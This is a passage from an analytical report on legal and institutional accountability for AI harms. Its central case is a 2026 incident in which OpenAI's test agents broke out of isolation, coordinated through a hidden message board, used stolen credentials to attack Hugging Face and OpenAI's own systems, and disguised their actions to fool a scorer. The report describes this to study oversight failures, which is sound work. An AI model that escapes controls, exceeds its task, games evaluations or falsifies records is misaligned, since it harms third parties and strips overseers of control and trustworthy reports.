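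In its statement, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. A dangerous system could do damage before that process finishes. One compromise would be to let a regulator halt a system immediately for a few days. The halt would then lapse unless the regulator had published its reasons or, if the evidence was secret, given them to a judge.

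### What a court needs

The fish farm can complain to the regulator, but it can't press the night supervisor's button or call a meeting of the packaging company's board. If the regulator does nothing, the farm can ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to stop doing something. Disobeying an injunction can lead to heavy fines or even prison for the people responsible.

Courts are better suited to stopping a continuing harmful practice than harm that happens over a single weekend. A court can issue an emergency order within a day, but it needs a claimant with a legal right to protect and some evidence of serious harm. The fish farm would have to know by Saturday night that the trout were dying and where the ink had come from. Blycha and colleagues complain that courts answer questions about AI agents slowly and only after the fact. California, for example, sued OpenAI in November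 2026 over cyberattacks that included one in July. A fast order may also be wrong, as the Ninth Circuit decided when it lifted the one that kept Perplexity's shopping assistant off Amazon.

### Why someone with the power may not use it

Suppose a deployer learns that its system has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm, which is an expected harm of $500,000. Stopping the system would cost the deployer $200,000 in lost business, so stopping is worthwhile if we count everyone's losses.

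But suppose the deployer expects to pay for only a fifth of any harm, because some victims may never discover what hurt them, others may be unable to prove it, and the deployer may have too few assets to pay them all. It then weighs an expected cost of $100,000 against the $200,000 and carries on.

More generally, if p is the chance of harm, H its size, s the share the deployer expects to pay and C the cost of stopping, the deployer stops only when

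s × p × H > C.

With these figures, the deployer would stop only if it expected to pay more than 40% of the harm. We can instead vary the chance of harm. If everyone's losses count, the deployer should stop once that chance exceeds 0.4%, but if it pays only a fifth of the harm, it will wait until the chance exceeds 2%. Between those two figures, it may keep the system running even if it understands the danger and has a working stop button.

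Knight, by contrast, bore most of the cost itself and had a strong reason to stop, but its staff didn't know what was happening or when to disconnect. Making Knight pay more to others would have done little to help its staff that morning.

An overseer makes a similar calculation with her own job at stake. If the night supervisor stops the lines whenever there is a 1% chance of disaster, 99 out of 100 stops will prove unnecessary, and each time the production manager will ask her why he missed his target. The company could promise never to penalise a stop made in good faith and end the manager's bonus for units shipped.

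Some of those with the authority to stop a system may use it too readily. The Commerce Department didn't lose any revenue when Anthropic switched off its models, but it might have been blamed for an attack that used them. Suppose a regulator in the example above counts all of the harm but only a tenth of the $200,000 cost of stopping. It would order a stop when the chance of harm was 0.04%, a tenth of the correct threshold.

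Smaller stops can help with both problems. Suppose the deployer could pause the system for an hour to investigate, at a cost of $5,000. Even if the deployer expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, the pause is worth its cost if it has more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of revealing a disaster in time to prevent it. Once the deployer knows the harm is coming, it will spend $200,000 to stop the system and avoid paying its $10 million share. Developers can make such pauses more likely by building systems that are cheap to pause.

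### Undoing what has already happened

Stopping the planning software on Sunday would have prevented further purchases, but it would not have emptied the warehouse of paperboard or removed the ink from the river. Whether anyone can undo an effect depends mostly on the effect, not on who has authority over the system.

Trades are among the easier things to reverse, because an exchange can cancel them. After Knight's accident, though, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, those with price swings of 30% or more. Knight had to honor the other trades. Exchanges have good reason to be strict, because an investor who sold shares to Knight at a high price had done nothing wrong and may already have spent the money. Cancelling the sale would have moved part of Knight's loss to that investor.

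Under the AI Act, withdrawing a product keeps it from reaching new customers, while recalling it means getting it back from existing customers or disabling it. Anthropic could in effect recall Fable 5 in an evening because customers used it through Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic had published the model for download, nobody could have carried out a recall, even if the government had ordered one.

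Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models it had trained on customers' photos after misleading them about how it used the technology. This kept Everalbum from benefiting further from its misconduct. But deletion doesn't reverse decisions the model has already made, and it can destroy evidence, so a regulator may need to have a model switched off but preserved until the investigation is over. The EU's AI Office can order a company to keep any data and documents needed to assess whether it followed the rules.

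Article 14 would let an overseer reverse a system's output, which is a remedy when the output is a decision on paper. A benefits office can reinstate a payment that its software wrongly stopped, but it can't easily help a claimant who was evicted in the meantime. Other effects can't be reversed, such as the release of someone's medical records to a stranger. The packaging company can pay for new trout, but that compensates for the damage without reversing it, and the river may need months to recover before trout can live in it.

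People can still prepare for irreversible effects by delaying the actions that cause them. The EU's cancellation duty works only on unexecuted orders, so it is most useful when there is some time between decision and execution. Exchanges can't slow every trade, but most factories don't need their paperboard ordered within a second. If the planning software had held large purchases for an hour and someone had given the night supervisor the login, she could have cancelled the order.

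## Who authorised, noticed and stopped the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and overseer of the agents, and Hugging Face was a third party. Although OpenAI filled three of these roles, it wasn't easy to tell who was in charge, because some of the people there who saw the warning signs weren't the ones who led its response to incidents.

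### A test with the safeguards off

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent has to use one specified weakness in a target program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. It switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to see what the models could do without them.

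OpenAI was entitled to authorise this on its own machines but not to authorise an attack on Hugging Face, just as the packaging plant's operations director had no right to permit ink in the river. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI tried to authorise the attack. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later studied the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' instructions made clear that they should use only the specified weakness. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway.

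About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

The agents took much of their direction from other agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared internal service, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 took part in the attack. One agent gave out around a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, although it had no permission to attack anyone and so could not authorise others to do so. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this agent.

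An AI model that METR used to review the records also had trouble with this point. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description. The reviewing model suggested that this might be less worrying than it looked because the other agents had approved it.

### The warnings

The trouble began in May, when agents that couldn't get the files they needed for their tasks started leaving each other notes. On 26 May some of them reached the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI noticed around that time.

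On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In its report, OpenAI gave no reason for that advice but conceded that some early signals could, with hindsight, have triggered a faster response.

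A week later the agents generated so much traffic that the service went down. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it, closed the routes they knew about, and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

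The decision to resume is harder to defend than the advice of 27 June. An on-call engineer has to judge quickly from an alert that may mean little. By 7 July, OpenAI had had two days to examine a serious compromise, and it then launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Unlike the recipients of Knight Capital's 97 warning emails, who didn't read them, people at OpenAI read the alert and understood part of it, but their findings apparently didn't reach the leaders who needed them.

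### The attack and how it ended

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Early on 11 July, one of them used other people's credentials to obtain confidential information from Hugging Face's servers. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on those servers. Over the next two days they copied private data and source code and gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure.

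OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's explanation is more convincing, because it drew on the agents' written reasoning and because, within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They held back from handing them in because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had got an answer by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so, as METR understands it, the agents could have got perfect scores by handing in the answers they already had.

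Impossible tasks made all this more likely. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that some outside process ended their runs. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents. Hugging Face is therefore the only party known to have intervened deliberately during the attack. It had no authority over the agents and could only shut them out of its own systems.

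OpenAI stopped the test six days later, after agents had attacked its own infrastructure. Its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an OpenAI store and took control of one of the underlying machines. OpenAI had the authority to halt the test, but it took more than five hours to find out what was happening and act on it.

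OpenAI has since changed its rules for such alerts. Staff called in for a severe alert are now supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, the activity could continue unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI also plans to clarify who may pause a test, who tells affected outsiders and who approves a restart, which suggests that this wasn't clear enough before.

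It estimates that its new monitoring, which has AI models read other models' reasoning as they work, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but the company is judging its own monitoring with hindsight, and the June alert shows that a warning isn't enough by itself.

### How long it lasted and who noticed

Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in on 16 July, in a blog post that described "tens of thousands of automated actions" (quoted in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Fortune, 2026). California sued OpenAI in November and gave its version of events in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

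| Account | How long the attack lasted | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Until 13 July, when it cut off access | Hugging Face, which disclosed a break-in on 16 July |
| OpenAI | 11 to 13 July, after agents reached the internet on 8 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool on 19 July; staff made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |
| METR | 11 to 13 July, with activity falling sharply on 12 July | Outside the scope of its investigation |
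| California | About two and a half days | Hugging Face, which told OpenAI days later |

Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ mostly because they start counting at different points. Two and a half days fits the period from the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data to the loss of access. Counting from when the agents got out of their test environment gives more than five days. Agents had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, but OpenAI found no evidence linking that to the July attack.

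It is only partly clear who noticed what first. By every account, Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's tool raised the alert about OpenAI's systems, but nobody had yet connected that alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own evidence included the address of an OpenAI server.

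California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. This fits the order of events, since OpenAI knew of the break-in before its own alert, but it conflicts with OpenAI's statement that its own tool raised the alert and that it was the one to tell Hugging Face whose agents were responsible. The companies' messages to each other from 17 to 20 July should show which of them first linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and a court could order the companies to produce them.

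OpenAI called the attack the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", while California calls it "entirely foreseeable". On the facts OpenAI has published, California's argument is stronger. *Hughes v Lord Advocate* distinguishes between a type of harm and the way it comes about. Few people would have predicted the way this attack came about, with 700 agents organising themselves into teams. But by 7 July OpenAI had records of agents escaping to the internet, using strangers' credentials and taking over an internal service. An attack on an outside company was the same type of event on a larger scale.

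### Six days inside OpenAI

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's safety committee. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported.

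OpenAI also let in two METR employees and the Redwood researcher, who spent six days at its offices over three visits. They had planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a much simpler search for agents that had used the message board. In total, they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

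METR checked how complete this was by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. It estimates that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. That is strong evidence about what the agents did, with some qualifications:

- The agents had falsified some of the records. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had disguised. The cases METR found were small experiments, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.
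- Three people couldn't read that much text, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. METR saw no sign that it lied but wasn't confident of being able to tell.
- They couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away.

OpenAI's control over the investigation matters more for accountability. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions, nearly all about the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards and its own response. METR therefore did not examine why staff let the test run on 27 June, although that date fell within the period.

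OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the terms. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR stated that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise.

Online critics of the report said the team was far too small and the scope too narrow. Some said that no other industry would call an investigation independent if the company under investigation could edit the result and decide whether to invite the investigators back. They wanted investigators to have access closer to what the NTSB has after a crash, required by law for serious incidents.

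METR had acknowledged part of the problem in a footnote, writing that its reluctance to discourage developers from bringing in outsiders had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions, said OpenAI had been very forthcoming, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

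Without METR, the public would have only OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked, which METR's findings contradict. In Bovens's terms, however, METR could question OpenAI but was not free to judge its conduct or impose consequences. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, the NTSB could examine Uber's staffing and its failure to review recordings, and the public learned the most about Uber's responsibility from those findings.

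METR wanted a broader inquiry. On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, it published a proposal for how independent investigators could examine an AI agent's tendencies after an incident. The investigators would also ask whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation at OpenAI covered none of these.

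### What OpenAI had to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", but the law limits that term to dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining possibility is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

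OpenAI could argue that its agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. METR found that when they reasoned about falsifying records, their target was always the scorer, never people. California could answer that the agents also evaded OpenAI's network controls, and that ExploitGym is designed to measure hacking, not deception. If the duty applied, the report was due in early August. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests, so outsiders can't readily check whether a developer has filed one.

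Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets more precise deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, the deadline would have been 25 July.

But the Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, and OpenAI never put its research model on the market. The exemption is harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran only about one in twenty of the agents. The Commission also couldn't fine developers of such models until 2 August, after the attack was over.

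If these laws didn't require a report, they have a serious gap. They deal mostly with injuries and products on sale, while this attack harmed a company's computers and came from a model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

### California's lawsuit

American states already had broader powers to demand answers. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California served its own at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Pennsylvania joined a group of states demanding more openness, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which wrongly describes the experimental model as one that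 OpenAI had released.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or deceptive, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. A public nuisance is a condition that harms or endangers the community at large, such as a polluted river. California says OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it threatens anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

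California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint's heading doesn't mention damages, so Hugging Face would probably need its own claim to recover its losses.

The nuisance claim will be stronger if the danger is continuing, which may be why the state's complaint goes well beyond the July attack. It alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening pages don't define "lost control", so the total could include anything from a brief lapse to another break-in. California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public material and redacted messages that describe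 only some of the incidents. If so, OpenAI gave far more information to the investigators it had invited, whose report it could redact, than to an official who could take it to court.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office. His objection has some force, because four days before California sued, four nonprofits had prepared a complaint under the same unfair competition law against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other alleged incidents, including access to an Australian government health database and a false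 report to the Philadelphia police.

But the argument could also hurt OpenAI in court. If every major developer knew about the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to claim that nobody could have expected the attack. The attorney general says that OpenAI's poor security practices made it foreseeable (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A Californian statute, AB 316, also prevents OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the agents acted autonomously. OpenAI can still argue that its precautions were reasonable given what it knew at the time, but to do so it will have to explain the advice of 27 June and the restart on 7 July.

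## Who gains from the output, and does the gain bring a duty to pay?

California's demand for OpenAI's profits rests on the old idea that nobody should keep the gains from an activity and leave others with the damage. To apply it, a court must work out who gained, and usually several parties did.

Suppose the packaging plant sold its surplus boxes that weekend for $200,000. The money might have gone to these people:

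| Recipient | Amount | Paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | $160,000 | Paperboard and ink |
| Plant workers | $15,000 | Overtime |
| Power and haulage companies | $10,000 | Electricity and delivery |
| Shareholders | $7,500 | Profit after tax |
| Software firm | $3,000 | Licence fee |
| The state | $2,500 | Tax on the profit |
| Production manager | $2,000 | Bonus |

These are receipts, which aren't the same as gains, because the suppliers had to make the paperboard and the workers gave up their weekend. The table also leaves out the customers. Someone who would have paid 50 cents for a box and got it for 40 is ten cents better off, but no account book records that gain. The fish farm lost trout worth, say, $60,000, eight times what the shareholders made.

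Each party's share of the gain depends partly on who can block the activity. In Zhang and Xu's model of AI agents on platforms, the user, the AI company and the platform each receive their Shapley value, which is a party's average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join. If a shopping assistant creates $12 of value and the platform can shut it out, all three parties are needed, so each gets $4. If the user and the AI company could create $6 without the platform's consent, the platform's share would fall to $2 and the others would get $5 each, even though no party had changed what it does or become better able to prevent an accident.

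### Who owns the output?

The boxes belong to the packaging company, because it bought the paperboard. Ownership of text, pictures and code is more complicated. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had tried to register copyright in a picture with his computer system as its only author. The court held that American copyright law requires a human author. Two months earlier, the US Copyright Office had concluded that writing prompts doesn't, on its own, give a person enough control over the result to be its author. Someone who edits or arranges the output can own copyright in that contribution. Britain's 1988 copyright act instead treated whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author.

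If the plant's software wrote a sales brochure without human help, American competitors could copy the text. The company could still use the brochure and keep whatever it earned from it, so a party can gain from output that nobody owns.

OpenAI and Anthropic both assign to their customers any rights they have in the output, though they may have none. This benefits customers, but it also supports the suppliers' position that customers are responsible for the output and any harm it causes. Copyright determines who can stop other people from copying a text, but it doesn't settle who is responsible if the text defames someone.

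### The argument from benefit

Judges have long explained vicarious liability, under which employers pay for wrongs their employees commit, by the idea that whoever benefits from an activity should bear its burdens. In the Scottish case *Duncan v Findlater* (1839), Lord Brougham said he was liable for his servant's acts because they were "being done for my benefit and under my direction". The legal scholar Gregory Keating defended a modern version in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (1997). Keating argues that a business that exposes other people to risk for its own advantage should treat the resulting accidents as a cost of the business, and that it is unfair to leave that cost with victims who don't share the advantage.

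The argument fits the fish farm well because the farm doesn't buy boxes. It is weaker between people who expose each other to similar risks and gain about equally, such as two drivers on the same road.

Employers often have to pay for harmful acts that brought them no profit, so "benefit" must mean more than profit from the act itself. In *Bushey v United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to a Coast Guard ship turned some wheels on the wall of the dry dock and flooded it. The Coast Guard gained nothing from this, but the court made the government pay because accidents of that general kind come with keeping a crew on a ship. The employer doesn't have to be a business either. In *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), a prisoner working in a prison kitchen dropped a sack of rice on the catering manager. Britain's Supreme Court held the ministry liable, although it ran the kitchen to feed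 prisoners and not to make money.

In both cases the benefit came from the activity as a whole, so the deployer of an AI agent can't avoid a duty to pay by pointing out that the particular action lost it money. Who should pay is also a separate question from how much. The packaging company's shareholders made $7,500, but nothing in Keating's reasoning limits the fish farm's compensation to that amount.

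### Other people gained too

If gain creates a duty to pay, the customers who got cheap boxes should apparently pay too, and so should the state that taxed the profit.

Part of the answer is that customers do pay, through prices. Suppose the plant expects to cause $60,000 of damage once every five years, or $12,000 a year on average, and sells six million boxes a year. If it has to compensate its victims, it can add a fifth of a cent to the price of each box. This spreads the loss among people who gained, without the fish farm having to sue thousands of customers.

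This works less well when the activity has no price. A programmer who publishes an AI agent for free may gain very little from it, while a company that downloads it saves a lot of money. In that case, the argument from benefit implies that the company deploying the agent should pay.

The principle that whoever gains from a system should pay for its harm also causes problems when most of the gain goes to people who never pay for the system. Imagine a flood-forecasting model that is worth $10 million a year to the public, earns its developer $1 million, and causes $2 million of harm through false alarms. A developer that has to pay for all the harm will shut the model down, at a net loss to society of $8 million a year. But this doesn't justify making the victims bear the $2 million loss. The public could subsidise the model, so that those who gain would still pay for the damage.

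### Gain and the power to prevent harm

More seriously, a party can gain a great deal and have no way of preventing the harm. The suppliers received more than anyone else that weekend, but they knew nothing about the tank. The engineer at the software firm who noticed the missing variable received only a salary. If bargaining power determines the shares, as in Zhang and Xu's model, there is no reason to expect the party that gains most to be the one best placed to take precautions.

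Lord Brougham's sentence partly answers this, because it mentions direction as well as benefit. Courts have required more than gain before making someone pay. The employer also started the work, chose the people who did it and could tell them how to do it. Under that combined test, the packaging company would have a duty to pay, but the suppliers would not. The software firm would also have that duty if its own technicians ran the plant's system for a fee per box, since it would then direct the work and profit from each run.

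So gain is best treated as a reason why a party can't complain about paying once something else connects it to the harm. On its own, gain is a weak reason to make a party pay. In practice, though, it can be easier to prove than control, because gains usually leave invoices, while the records of who controlled an AI agent may be spread across several companies' private logs.

### Ownership without liability

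In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "ownership without liability" among four barriers to holding anyone accountable for computer failures. Software companies were demanding strong property rights in their programs while using their licences to disclaim responsibility for what the programs did. People who gain from owning other kinds of property are usually responsible for the harm it causes. The owner of a building, for example, collects the rent and is held responsible if a balcony falls on a passer-by.

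AI suppliers' contracts have changed the ownership half of this arrangement, because the customer now gets the output while the supplier still owns the model. The liability half is mostly as Nissenbaum found it. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's terms of use for individuals offered the service "as is" and capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For someone who had paid $20 a month for a year, the cap was $240, even if an AI agent had deleted $50,000 worth of work. A business using the service under the same terms had to indemnify OpenAI, that is, cover OpenAI's costs if outsiders sued over the business's use.

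Suppliers do accept one large risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all promise to defend business customers against claims that output infringes someone's copyright, subject to conditions such as leaving the supplier's filters on. This departs from the licences that Nissenbaum criticised, and it shows that suppliers can carry a risk when customers insist on it. Large companies were worried about copyright claims and had the bargaining power to get protection. A promise to cover damage to a river would benefit fish farms more than the customers negotiating the contract.

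*Agents Aren’t Agents*, a paper on AI and agency law, explains why individual users have trouble resisting such terms. American courts generally let people modify an agent's duties by contract if the principal consents, and users of large platforms consent without real power to bargain. Suppliers can also require private arbitration and forbid users to sue as a group. Some professions have duties that no contract can remove. California, for example, licenses talent agencies and forbids them to split fees with employers. But most of the work AI agents do, such as managing email or selling things, has no equivalent rule.

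These clauses bind only the people who agreed to them. The fish farm never signed anything, so the cap in the software firm's licence can't reduce the farm's claim. The cap only affects which of the two companies bears the cost. If the packaging company pays the farm $60,000 and its licence limits claims to a year's fees, it may recover little from the firm whose engineers forgot the tank. That firm then has less reason to avoid similar mistakes.

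### Giving up the profit

Damages are based on what the victim lost, while disgorgement requires the wrongdoer to hand over what it gained. The gain can be much larger or much smaller than the loss.

At the plant, the weekend's profit before tax was $10,000, so disgorgement would take much less from the company than the $60,000 it owes in damages. With a dishonest shopping assistant, disgorgement could take more than damages. Suppose the company running it takes a hidden commission of 50 cents on each of two million orders, and shoppers overpay by an average of ten cents per order. Damages of $200,000 would leave the company $800,000 ahead, with an incentive to do it again, while disgorgement would take the whole $1 million.

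Courts often make disloyal agents give up their gains (disgorgement), even where the principal can't prove a loss. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, an AI provider that favoured its business partners over its users could have to surrender the referral fees, compensate users for their losses, and perhaps forfeit its own service fees for the period of disloyalty. Disgorgement is a weak deterrent, though, if most cheating goes unnoticed. Even a company that expects to be caught half the time comes out ahead on average if it loses only its profit when caught. Governments therefore ask for penalties as well as disgorgement, as California has done with OpenAI.

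California may find the profit hard to calculate. The ExploitGym run that led to the attack on Hugging Face earned no revenue. The state could argue that OpenAI gained indirectly, by saving money on isolating its tests or by releasing models sooner, but it would have to put a figure on that gain. The figure would be unrelated to what Hugging Face spent on cleaning up. The order that made Everalbum delete its facial-recognition models avoided the need to calculate a profit by taking away the product, although the people in the photos received no money from it.

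### The Windfall Clause

Some proposals would share AI companies' gains whether or not anyone did anything wrong. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits became enormous relative to the world economy. OpenAI helped fund the work.

The payment rises in brackets, like income tax. O’Keefe and colleagues calculate it for a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they take world output to be $268 trillion:

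| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the profit. Because each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, the company always keeps more by earning more. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors could lawfully sign such a promise because its expected cost is low. The company would probably never owe much, and it would gain goodwill in the meantime.

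The same feature makes the clause nearly useless to people harmed before a company's profits become very large. World output is now above $100 trillion, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $100 billion. OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A company could also cause terrible damage while losing money and owe nothing.

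Workers who lose their jobs to AI have a better chance of being paid, since compensating them is one of the clause's stated purposes. But O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the money should repair harm from AI or do as much good as possible, and under the second aim, all of it might go to malaria prevention. They do suggest letting individuals go to court over how the fund is managed, so displaced workers could at least question its managers.

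### A foundation that owns a quarter of the company

OpenAI once had its own profit-sharing rule, which capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement that replaced it in October 2025, in which all shareholders hold ordinary stock that gains value as the company does. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received 26%, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

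The foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was shares and $26.8 billion was rights to shares. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of the total. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because it started the year with $14 million and got its shares only in October. Giving has since increased. OpenAI reported in December 2026 that it had made $1 billion in new grants over eight months, with several hundred million already paid. The Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out that much of the fortune still exists only on paper.

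OpenAI said the foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment, part of it for curing diseases. The New York Times reports that the foundation's priorities also include reducing the downsides of AI. This work could do a great deal for the public, and the part on AI safety might prevent some future harm, but it gives existing victims no claim to the money. Hugging Face can ask the foundation for a grant, like any other organisation, but the break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents doesn't entitle it to one.

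The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI not paying victims. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay them $100 million, the foundation's shares would lose roughly $26 million in value. Its directors might decide that paying promptly serves the mission better, but the shares give them a reason to hesitate.

### Public funds

During 2026, politicians and AI companies proposed giving the public a direct share of the gains. In April, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would pay citizens dividends from AI-driven growth (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" (*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). In June, President Trump said he would discuss public stakes with AI companies, although no legal mechanism for this existed (Stan, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI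 as Sanders wants 50%*, 2026). By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea that leading AI companies should each give 5% of their equity to US funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a yearly payout of 5% would give everyone in America just over $1,000. That fits the fund's projected size, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but the cash would be hard to raise. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund couldn't sell its shares and would depend on dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies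 don't make a profit. Roll Call also described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

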